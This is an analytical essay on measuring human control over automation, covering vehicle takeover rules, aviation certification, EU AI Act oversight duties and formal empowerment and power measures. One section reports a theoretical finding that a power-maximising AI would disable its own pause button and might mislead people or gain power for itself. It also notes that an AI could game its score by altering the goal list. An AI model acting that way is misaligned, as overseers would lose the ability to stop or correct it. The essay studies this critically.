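UN Regulation No. 157 covers that driver. It applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed while the driver does something else. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains the text, and the current version includes amendments in force since January 2023 (UNECE, 2023).

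When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. The system must check throughout that the driver is in the seat and awake enough to respond. UNECE also requires the car to shut off films and other distractions on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the demand, although this doesn't affect the driver's own phone.

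The 2022 amendments in UNECE's *UN R157* raised the system's top speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour but kept the ten-second minimum warning. A car at top speed now covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds, compared with about 170 before.

In the simulator experiment described earlier, 90 per cent of distracted drivers had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds. Ten seconds would leave them two or three more seconds to work out what was happening around them, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed far longer. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to stop if nobody responds, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Stopping on a fast road carries some risk, but the driver's attention is no longer the only safeguard.

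The regulation therefore guarantees drivers a certain amount of time without requiring anyone to measure how much they need. This makes approval easier, because an inspector can time the car's warning without volunteers, but nobody has to show that a particular warning works for a particular kind of driver.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists late changes to the requirements in one of them, UN Regulation No. 185, for what happens when the system can't continue. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. Separate amendments to Regulation 157 go to a vote in March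 2027, according to UNECE (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the new rules but warned regulators not to underestimate what they demand of people who supervise such systems.

For Level 2 cars, whose drivers must always watch the road, a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance prohibits the assistance from adversely affecting the driver's control of the car. The formal measures of power have no equivalent principle, because an extra feature that the driver may ignore can never lower the score.

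### Pilot response after the 737 MAX

After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB requested test methods and wanted the FAA to write them into its rules and guidance. It also asked that Boeing's safety assessments account for every alert a crew might face at once.

Under the FAA's August 2024 circular on system safety assessment, AC 25.1309-1B, an applicant who relies on a crew's action has to verify that the cockpit gives the necessary indication, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. These are the right things to check, but the test is looser than the NRC's because it sets no fixed margin and doesn't require the applicant to time every crew.

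European guidance on the same rule gives pilots more credit. If engineers judge that the crew will recognise the failure and that the response will not overload them, they may calculate as if the crew will always respond correctly. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. If 98 crews in 100 do so, the fault destroys an aircraft about once in 50 million flight hours. That is twenty times the limit of one in a billion flight hours that regulators use for catastrophic failures, but engineers who assumed a correct response every time would calculate a rate of zero.

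Boeing's redesign of MCAS made safety depend less on pilots' responses. The software now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and can't move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes give pilots more time to respond, and they probably protect passengers more than a better estimate of pilots' reaction times would.

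### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule on human oversight of AI, and it includes no test of whether the oversight works. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to

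- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

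The first three abilities concern knowledge, so the article covers much more than the controls an overseer is given. But it doesn't set a time limit for a stop or a minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch, and it doesn't require trying the arrangement on real people. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider could choose a metric for its overseers, such as the share of planted errors they find, but the article doesn't require it to.

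A personal assistant like OpenClaw would not normally count as high-risk. If it did, its stop word would look like the interruption procedure that Article 14 describes, and an assessor who had only the list of functions would find no problem. An assessor using the NRC's approach would ask a few ordinary users to stop the program during a mass deletion and count the messages they lost.

Gaube and colleagues cite Article 14 as one reason for their framework and identify three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching and correcting its errors, and working with it so well that the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Each aim would need a different test. Timing a takeover, for example, doesn't test whether a recruiter would notice that the software had rejected a good applicant.

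The article does not yet bind providers. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

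### High automation with high human control

These rules all restrict what the machine may leave to a person, based on what that person can do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers can often avoid the conflict between automation and human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects to scales like Sheridan and Verplank's, on which each step towards automation takes some control from the person. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both.

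His examples include the smartphone camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the user frames the picture, decides when to take it and deletes it if it is bad. Another is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief by pressing a button, within limits that prevent an overdose. Without those limits, patients would have more formal options, including a fatal dose, but less control over the outcome they want.

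Both examples are easy cases for the inequality. The photographer has plenty of time and can discard any mistake, and the pump blocks the worst error automatically. Pilots in a stalled airliner have neither advantage. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley uses research on monitoring to argue nearly the opposite of Shneiderman. She concludes that the more reliable and capable automation becomes, the less likely its operators are to know enough to take over when they have to. Shneiderman's axes also have no units, so researchers can't directly measure whether a new product has moved up on both.

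His advice to designers is more testable. He recommends continuous displays of what the machine is doing, informative feedback, and actions that people can take quickly and in small steps, and can reverse. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) develops a similar idea for people who supervise several automated processes and cannot watch each one. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it until a group of small children has passed, then let it resume. She might also tell it to turn further away from a tree, just this once. Each intervention ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on.

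Herrmann offers design arguments and examples but no trials. The design depends on users clearly noticing that the machine has resumed after an intervention expires. This is a mode change, and when Sarter and colleagues tracked airline pilots' eyes, the pilots often overlooked mode changes on a display in front of them.

Some of his examples would also keep operators' skills in use. A plant operator with a spare pump ready might ignore a warning that the old one is about to fail, to find out how far to trust the prediction. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) supports handing work back to people from time to time. Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then ran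 the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those whose engine task stayed automated throughout. The benefit came from briefly using less automation, so the experiment doesn't show that a design can be high on both of Shneiderman's axes at the same moment.

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 59 Swedish drivers used a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope with the conditions. These drivers took control faster on average when they needed to, although both groups had the same automation. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

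## Published measures that model the person's limits

A score that assumes the best possible use of each command would be the same for both groups of Swedish drivers, even though one group took control sooner. Three recent measures instead model what a person does. Effective empowerment measures the information in the actions people actually take. Individual power measures how reliably a person would attain each of many goals. Goal revelation measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

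### Information in what people actually do

In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed a version of classical empowerment for AI assistants that drops the maximum and measures the information a person's actions do carry into the future, given the way that person behaves. If *A* is the person's action and *S′* is the later state,

effective empowerment = *I*(*A*; *S′*), with *A* chosen as the person would choose it.

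This is easier to compute in complicated systems because it doesn't require searching through every possible way of acting. It also makes the score depend on the person. In the small inbox example, a user who doesn't know the wording of "stop" has 1 bit of classical empowerment but zero effective empowerment, because the mail is deleted whatever she types.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train an assistant that completes a programmer's code. The information that a programmer's next piece of text adds to the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that text, so a programmer typing something routine has low effective empowerment. The researchers trained the assistant to write the routine part and stop where the programmer's next move becomes hard to predict. To find those points, they had a language model estimate the probability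 of each stretch of text in stored programs, and used the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold as each training example. A language model also wrote the stored programs, so the assistant never learned from human typing.

Eighteen people then tried a programming problem alone for 25 minutes and with each of two assistants for 15 minutes, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy the trained assistant more than the untrained one, whose suggestions the researchers had cut to a fixed length. The trained assistant made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. The study suggests that people like an assistant that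 stops sooner. It used competition problems, and the researchers did not report whether participants solved more of them with the trained assistant.

### Why skilled operators score badly

Giving predictable typing a low score does no harm when deciding what an assistant should type, but it is a problem when the score is meant to measure an operator's control, because experts are often predictable. Suppose a machine has reliable "run" and "stop" commands, and stopping is right in one case out of a hundred that look alike to an outside observer. An expert who always chooses correctly has an effective empowerment of about 0.08 bits, because the choice is nearly always "run". Someone who presses the buttons at random has a full bit, despite being wrong half the time.

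So effective empowerment penalises a skilled operator whenever the job usually calls for the same action. If "run" and "stop" were right equally often, the expert would also score a full bit. The difference between 0.08 bits and 1 bit depends on how often the machine needs stopping, not on the operator's ability.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could work out when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them, but they have not tested this on risky actions. The assistant in their user study could continue as long as the probability of the whole stretch stayed above one in sixteen. With the same threshold, an agent could approve 137 requests in a row on behalf of the earlier user who approves 98 per cent of its requests. If 20 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, two or three of those 137 would be. In a cockpit, an assistant following the same rule would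 take over the routine flying that keeps pilots in practice.

### Bystanders in a small grid

Raising one person's effective empowerment can also lower someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goals. They trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

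They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

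The rate ranges from 27 to 96 per cent across all the conditions, but it is at most 56 per cent for assistants trained on empowerment. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gives the assistant little reason to freeze them. Some harm came from doing nothing. In one layout the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not help the user.

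The rates are hard to apply to real settings because the program that generated the layouts looked for ones where boxes could trap the user, and both people were simulated. Under the researchers' definition, any loss counts as disempowerment, however small. If they applied it as written, an assistant that affected the bystander at random would disempower them in about half the layouts, so rates near 50 per cent mean little. The 96 per cent is much harder to explain by chance.

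The experiment also did not quite measure effective empowerment as defined. The definition depends on how people behave, but the estimation program makes everyone choose each action with equal probability. This avoids penalising predictable people, but it also leaves out people's skill. The result is closer to a measure of how much difference a random button press would make.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective significantly raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts, but the user reached fewer goals.

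### How reliably a person would attain each goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by what they could achieve if they wanted to. The designer supplies a list of possible goals, each defined by the states of the world in which it is attained, and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one. A computer uses these to calculate *C*, the probability that the person would attain the goal, reduced for delay. If the goal is already attained, *C* is 1. Otherwise it is a discount rate times the average *C* of the states that could come next. With a discount rate of 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a *C* of 0.73.

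Individual power combines these numbers into one:

individual power = log₂ (sum of *C*^*ζ* over all the goals), with *ζ* greater than 1.

The formula follows from a list of requirements:

- The score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goal is which, and rises whenever any goal becomes more attainable.
- Goals that are equally attainable in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher, and goals the person could never attain add nothing.
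- Being able to attain a few goals reliably is better than being able to attain more goals unreliably.
- Delaying every goal by the same amount does not change the ranking of two situations.
- If a person faces two unrelated situations at once, the scores add up.

The first two make the score an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. The preference for reliability makes each term curve upwards, and the requirement about delay makes each term a power of *C*. The outer function has to be a logarithm for the scores of two unrelated situations to add up, because the probability of attaining a goal in both is the product of the separate probabilities.

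The exponent *ζ* determines how much reliability affects the score. Someone who can always attain two goals scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can attain any of four goals half the time scores zero if *ζ* is 2, because each goal contributes a quarter. If *ζ* were 1, both people would score 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham prefer *ζ* = 2 for symmetry. With *k* possible outcomes, a person who can bring about any of them scores log₂ *k*. If chance alone decides, each outcome has a probability of 1/*k* and the score is (1 − *ζ*) log₂ *k*. Setting *ζ* to 2 puts complete helplessness as far below zero as complete control is above it. No evidence about operators supports this convention.

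Unlike effective empowerment, individual power ranks the expert above the person who presses buttons at random. The expert would succeed at either goal, running the machine or stopping it, and scores 1 bit no matter how rarely stopping is right. The random presser would achieve each goal half the time and scores −1 bit. In the inbox example, a user who doesn't know the wording of "stop" always achieves "delete the old mail" and never achieves "keep it", so her score is zero. If she had a one in three chance of typing a recognised phrase in time, her score would be about 0.15 bits.

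### The best size of a menu

Because the model allows for mistakes, adding options can lower individual power. Heitzig and Potham assume a person choosing from *k* options, each of which leads to a different goal. The person tends to choose the right one, and a number *β* describes how strongly. If *β* is 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. In general, the probability of picking correctly is

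*p* = e^*β* / (e^*β* + *k* − 1).

There are *k* goals, each attained with probability *p*, so individual power is log₂ (*k* × *p*^*ζ*), or

log₂ *k* − *ζ* log₂ ((e^*β* + *k* − 1) / e^*β*).

The first part is the classical score, which rises with every option. The second part is the cost of mistakes, which also rises. The difference is greatest when e^*β* + *k* − 1 equals *ζk*, so the best menu size is

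*k* = (e^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1).

With *β* = 3 and *ζ* = 2, this comes to 19 options. The table compares that menu with a shorter and a longer one.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Classical empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

Individual power is slightly lower for a menu of 100 options than for a menu of 4, while classical empowerment is more than three times as high. An assistant that maximised classical empowerment would therefore offer as many options as it could, while one that maximised individual power would stop at about 19.

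But 19 options are too many for an emergency panel, because the person picks the wrong one almost half the time. Whatever the value of *β*, the best menu at *ζ* = 2 lets the person succeed only slightly more than half the time. If a designer required 90 per cent success, as ISO 26262 does for faults in class C2, the same person could have only 3 options. Raising *ζ* to 10 would lower the formula's answer to 2. Choosing *ζ* therefore means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable, and Heitzig and Potham's argument from symmetry does not cover that decision.

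The best menu size is also very sensitive to *β*, rising from 6 options when *β* is 2 to 54 when it is 4. A designer who measured *β* with rested volunteers and built a panel for tired operators could easily offer three times too many options.

OpenClaw's stop phrases show another weakness. If the user can only choose between "carry on" and one way of saying "stop", she has 0.86 bits of individual power at *β* = 3. If the program accepts twenty ways of saying "stop", the formula gives 0.32 bits, although the longer list probably helped real users. The model gives every phrase its own chance of being picked by mistake, so a user who wants to carry on types some version of "stop" half the time, which real people don't do. The fault is in the model of the person, not the formula for power, but a designer who used the two together would remove the extra phrases.

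### Asking twice

The same approach can show when a machine should ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants a machine to do either A or B but gives the wrong instruction 10 per cent of the time. If the machine acts at once, the person gets the right result 90 per cent of the time, and with a discount of 1 per cent per step *C* is 0.89. If the machine asks once for confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, *C* rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers *C* slightly, because the added delay and chances for mistakes outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. A machine that maximised classical empowerment would never ask, since that measure leaves out the person's mistakes.

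The calculation treats each answer as an independent attempt with the same error rate. If approval fatigue led this person to click "yes" without looking, the confirmation would catch no errors and only add delay.

### From attaining goals up to capacity

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how these measures relate. They suppose a person has one of *N* equally likely goals, and an observer watches what happens without knowing which goal it is. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events. If the observer could always identify the goal, goal revelation would be log₂ *N* bits.

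They prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ classical empowerment.

Classical empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it cannot carry more information. The goal affects events only through what the person does, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the person's actions carry into them. The floor comes from imagining an observer who always guesses that people wanted what they got. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into a minimum amount of information. With two goals, each attained 90 per cent of the time, the floor is 0.53 bits. (The argument for the floor requires that no outcome satisfies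 two goals at once.)

This ordering helps explain why effective empowerment ranks the random button presser so high. The information in a person's actions is the sum of goal revelation and information unrelated to the goal, such as slips and experiments. The random presser conveys one bit, and none of it is about the goal. Someone who always acts the same way in pursuit of the same goal conveys only information about the goal.

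Any of the four quantities can be large while the one below it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has three moves and wants to enter one particular room. A robot can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both. If the switches work, each move has eight distinguishable results, since the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait. Three moves give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of classical empowerment, but the person cannot enter any room. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms on any of three moves, or never enter one. That makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, and the person always gets to the right room. A robot that maximised classical empowerment would choose the switches.

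Goal revelation has the opposite weakness, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with a two-goal interface that delivers the intended goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. If somebody swaps the wiring, so that asking for either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still infer what the person wanted. The table compares the four cases. The empowerment figures for the two-goal interface assume that the person chooses once between two buttons.

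| Interface | Classical empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors don't | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors work, switches don't | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two buttons, wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two buttons, swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The last row assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button for the same goal. Someone who discovered the swap could recover by pressing the other button, if there was time. Pilots who are mistaken about the active mode face a similar problem.

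Individual power falls in both bad cases because it depends directly on whether people attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment guarantees anything about the other measures.

In ordinary situations the measures agree more often than these examples suggest. The researchers generated 50,000 random situations in groups of 50, each situation with eight actions and five outcomes, all of them possible goals. Classical empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best situation in 57.8 per cent of the groups. Two unrelated measures would agree in only 2 per cent, not the 50 per cent implied by the researchers' comparison with a coin flip. The simulation's design excluded controls that serve nobody's purpose, and agreement would be lower in a system with many of them.

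One author set the direction of this work, and Anthropic's Claude models carried out the derivations and drafted the text. The authors say they take full responsibility for it. Readers can check the doors-and-switches example by hand, but the general proofs deserve independent review.

### A minimum score from interaction logs

Designers can calculate individual power before a system is in use, but they need a model of what people would do in pursuit of goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a different floor, which an analyst can calculate from records of real use. It works even when one outcome satisfies several goals, and it needs only two averages. *P* is the share of interactions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. *K* is the average number of goals on the list that an outcome satisfied, whether or not anybody wanted them. If there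 are *N* goals on the list, then *K*/*N* is how often an outcome would satisfy a goal by chance, and

goal revelation ≥ *P* log₂ (*P* / (*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *P*) log₂ ((1 − *P*) / (1 − *K*/*N*)).

Suppose an agent's users have four possible goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one, so a random outcome would satisfy a user 25 per cent of the time. If users get what they want 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives a minimum of 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If success falls to 60 per cent after an update, the minimum falls to 0.40 bits, and at 25 per cent it is zero.

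As accuracy falls below 25 per cent, however, the formula's result rises again. If users never get what they want, it gives 0.42 bits, slightly more than at 60 per cent, because an observer can still infer from consistent failure that the user wanted one of the other three outcomes. Anyone who uses the floor as a monitor therefore has to check that *P* is above chance, and might do as well to report *P* and *K* themselves.

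Recording *P* is also difficult because the analyst has to know which goal each person was pursuing, and logs of approvals and interruptions don't contain that. A company could ask users at the start of a task, or have a second AI model infer the goal from the conversation, but then the score would depend on how accurately the model inferred the goal. In Yue's case, the log would have had to record that she wanted suggestions and no deletions.

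Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only to monitor a system and never to train it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement learns to corrupt the measurement.

### The model of the person and the list of goals

These scores depend on a model of the person, which may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in it could lead to "wishful thinking". If the model overrates an operator, the machine will treat options the operator cannot use as power, just as the classical measures do. To limit the damage, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the machine favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, since an action may score well only because the model is mistaken.

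Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' proofs also assume that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the state of the world, so they don't cover cases where part of that state is hidden from any of them. Heitzig and Potham's model can include what a person believes about the machine, but someone has to find out what those beliefs are.

The list of goals matters just as much. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer could distort the score by dividing some goals into many more versions than others. One remedy they consider, for simple cases, is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. In the doors and switches example, this would bring the original problem back. Three moves are enough to reach 64 different settings of the seven switches, so a person who makes no mistakes would have 6 bits of individual power with the switches working.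 With the doors working, the person can reach only five places, including the hub, which gives 2.3 bits. The measure scores the doors higher only because the list of goals leaves out the switch settings.

An AI that could influence the list could easily raise its score by doing so. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they are studying this problem in a companion paper.

### When the machine wants to stay on

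Heitzig and Potham designed individual power as part of an objective for AI systems, so they also ask how a machine that maximised it would treat its own off switch. In their example, a person has more power while the machine is running than while it is paused. A working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's score. The machine also assigns some probability to the person pressing the button at each step, and the person loses the machine's help during every pause.

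For a person with 100 bits of power while the machine runs and 90 while it is paused, the machine leaves the pause button working only if it expects a press less than about once in eleven steps. It would therefore disable the button for the people most likely to use it. The limit also falls as the machine becomes more useful. If the gap were 50 bits instead of 10, the approximate formula gives a limit of about one step in fifty. In most cases the machine would also disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would permanently lose its help.

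Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since the machine would refuse only when refusing increased people's power overall. But the machine would use its own model to judge this. People need a pause button most when the model is wrong, and a machine that consults the model before leaving the button enabled would withhold it at those times. Yue tried to stop her agent because it had lost an instruction, and its records would not have shown that she had a good reason.

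Designers could avoid the problem by making a pause button that the machine cannot alter and applying the score only to the machine's other choices. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure as a constraint on an assistant with another objective, but they do not analyse a protected off switch. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own.

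Heitzig and Potham also predict less dramatic side effects. Their machine might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them cooperate. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. However, their formula for combining scores across people protects bystanders better than an assistant that serves one user would. It gives most weight to those with the least power, and at one setting no gain to three other people can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to zero. All of these predictions come from mathematics and argument about small imagined situations. Nobody has yet reported how real people fare with a machine that follows this objective.

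One proposal for preventing dependence is to have the machine assume, at every step, a small chance that it will permanently stop working. This gives it an incentive to leave people able to manage without it. The incentive accounts for skill decay only if the model of the person includes the loss of skills that the machine has taken over.

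## Writing time, skill, opacity and latency into a measure

A measure of power reflects lost skill or a shortage of time only if its model of the person includes them. Heitzig and Potham leave that model open, but in most of their worked examples it is a single number for how often the person errs. That number stays the same when a deadline moves, when the person has gone a year without practice, or when the machine takes five seconds to obey. An engineer can account for these changes with the inequality *R* + *L* ≤ *B*. If the engineer knows how the time required varies from one occasion to the next, the inequality gives the probability that an intervention arrives in time, which can go directly into the formula for power.

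### An invented operator

The operator and all the numbers in this example are invented. The score squares the probability that the operator achieves each command's purpose, then adds the squares. This is individual power with *ζ* = 2, before the logarithm. It gives a rough count of dependable commands, so four perfectly reliable commands score 4.

Working by hand, the operator has 4 commands and can use each with probability 0.95. The score is 4 × 0.95², or 3.6. A designer then automates the process and gives the operator 16 commands, which raises the formal options from 2 bits to 4. But the operator now has to notice a problem, work out what the machine has been doing and find the right command, all within 10 seconds.

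Suppose the time required follows a log-normal curve, like the takeover times in the earlier example of two car warnings. Its median, *m*, is 13 seconds and its spread, *s*, is 0.5. The probability of responding in time is then

*p* = Φ( [ln(*B* − *L*) − ln *m*] / *s* ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations from its centre. With a 10-second window and no override latency, the point is 0.52 standard deviations below the centre, and *p* is 0.30. The rest of the table changes one thing at a time. Its scores use the rounded probabilities.

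| Situation | Commands | Median time required | Time left after latency | Chance of using each command | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 4 | – | – | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| Automation | 16 | 13 s | 10 s | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Automation, decayed skill | 16 | 18 s | 10 s | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Automation, 5-second override latency | 16 | 13 s | 5 s | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Automation, 30-second window | 16 | 13 s | 30 s | 0.95 | 14.4 |

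Every automated row has 4 bits of formal options, but the scores range from almost zero to four times the manual score. The formula would give the manual operator's score of 0.95 to someone with a median time of 4.4 seconds, which is plausible for a person who is already steering and has nothing to catch up on.

Latency does the most damage here because it takes up half the window, and few responses are quick enough to fit in the other half. With a 30-second window, the same 5 seconds would lower the chance of responding in time only from 0.95 to 0.90. An engineer who knows that an override takes 5 seconds therefore can't tell whether that is a problem until somebody has also measured the window and the operator's response time.

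Under the formula, a designer could bring the automated operator level with the manual one by lengthening the window from 10 seconds to 12.6. Doing so by adding commands instead would take 40 of them, even if the longer menu did not slow the operator.

Two refinements make the example more realistic. First, a timely response can still be wrong. If one in ten is, the chance in the last row falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and the score from 14.4 to 11.7. Second, the operator can do nothing. Heitzig and Potham require the list of goals to cover every state of the world, so leaving the machine alone also attains a goal, which adds 1 to each score. In bits, manual work then gives 2.2 and automation 1.3. The row with the 5-second latency gives almost exactly zero, a sensible figure for someone who can only watch, instead of about −6.

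### How much reliability should count

Automation scores worse because the engineer squares the probabilities. If the engineer adds them instead, which is the same as setting the exponent to 1, the automated operator scores 16 × 0.30 = 4.8 and the manual operator scores 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, so automation looks better.

Both sums are expected counts of working commands. If the operator tried every command once, on separate occasions, about 4.8 of the 16 automated commands would work, compared with 3.8 of the 4 manual ones. If the operator tried each twice, 1.4 of the automated commands would work both times, compared with 3.6 of the manual ones. An exponent of 2 weights each command by its chance of working twice in a row, and an exponent of 3 by its chance of working three times in a row.

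In an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) want an exponent above 1 so that a machine maximising the score has a reason to reduce uncertainty. This rules out simple addition but allows an exponent of 1.1. The two operators in this example tie at an exponent of about 1.2, while an exponent of 2 strongly favours manual work. Reporting the exponent at which two designs tie lets readers apply their own view of how much reliability matters.

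The right exponent probably depends on whether the operator can try again. Somebody adjusting the colours in a photograph loses little when a command fails, and a command that works 30 per cent of the time will work at least once in three attempts 66 per cent of the time. That person may be better off with 16 unreliable commands than with 4 reliable ones. The same reasoning does not apply to an operator who has one chance to stop a deletion. A designer could therefore use a low exponent for reversible actions and a high one for irreversible actions, but the two sets of scores would then be in different units and should not be added together.

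A simpler alternative is to count the commands that the operator can use at least 90 per cent of the time. ISO 26262 requires the same share of drivers for class C2. Manual work scores 4, automation with a 10-second window scores 0, and automation with a 30-second window scores 16. A manager can understand this count without any mathematics, but it treats a chance of 0.89 like a chance of 0.03, so an improvement that stops just short of 0.9 does not raise the score.

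All these versions weight the commands equally, so none should be used alone where one command matters more than the rest. Suppose 15 of the 16 automated commands work with probability 0.95 and the sixteenth, "stop", works with probability 0.03. The score is 13.5, nearly four times the manual operator's, but the operator can rarely stop the machine. Any report should therefore list the probability for "stop" separately.

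### Two buttons and a hidden mode

The calculation so far assumes that the operator knows what each command will do. This assumption does not hold when the machine has an opaque state, so even a quick, practised operator can fail to control the machine.

A machine might have two buttons and two equally likely modes. In one mode, the left button keeps the machine running and the right button stops it. In the other, the buttons swap effects. An operator who knows the mode has 1 bit of empowerment, because they can choose either outcome. An operator who doesn't know the mode has the same two working buttons but no empowerment, because either button is as likely to stop the machine as to keep it running.

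Now the designer adds an indicator that shows the right mode 90 per cent of the time. The operator who follows it gets the intended result 90 per cent of the time, and the empowerment is the capacity of a channel that garbles one message in ten:

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits.

An indicator that is 90% accurate therefore restores only about half of the information. The sum of squares gives the indicator a higher score, as the table shows, because it measures how often the operator succeeds.

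| What the operator knows | Chance of the intended result | Empowerment | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode | 100% | 1 bit | 2 |
| An indicator that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.62 |
| The same indicator, but the operator looks at it half the time | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.98 |
| Nothing about the mode | 50% | 0 bits | 0.5 |

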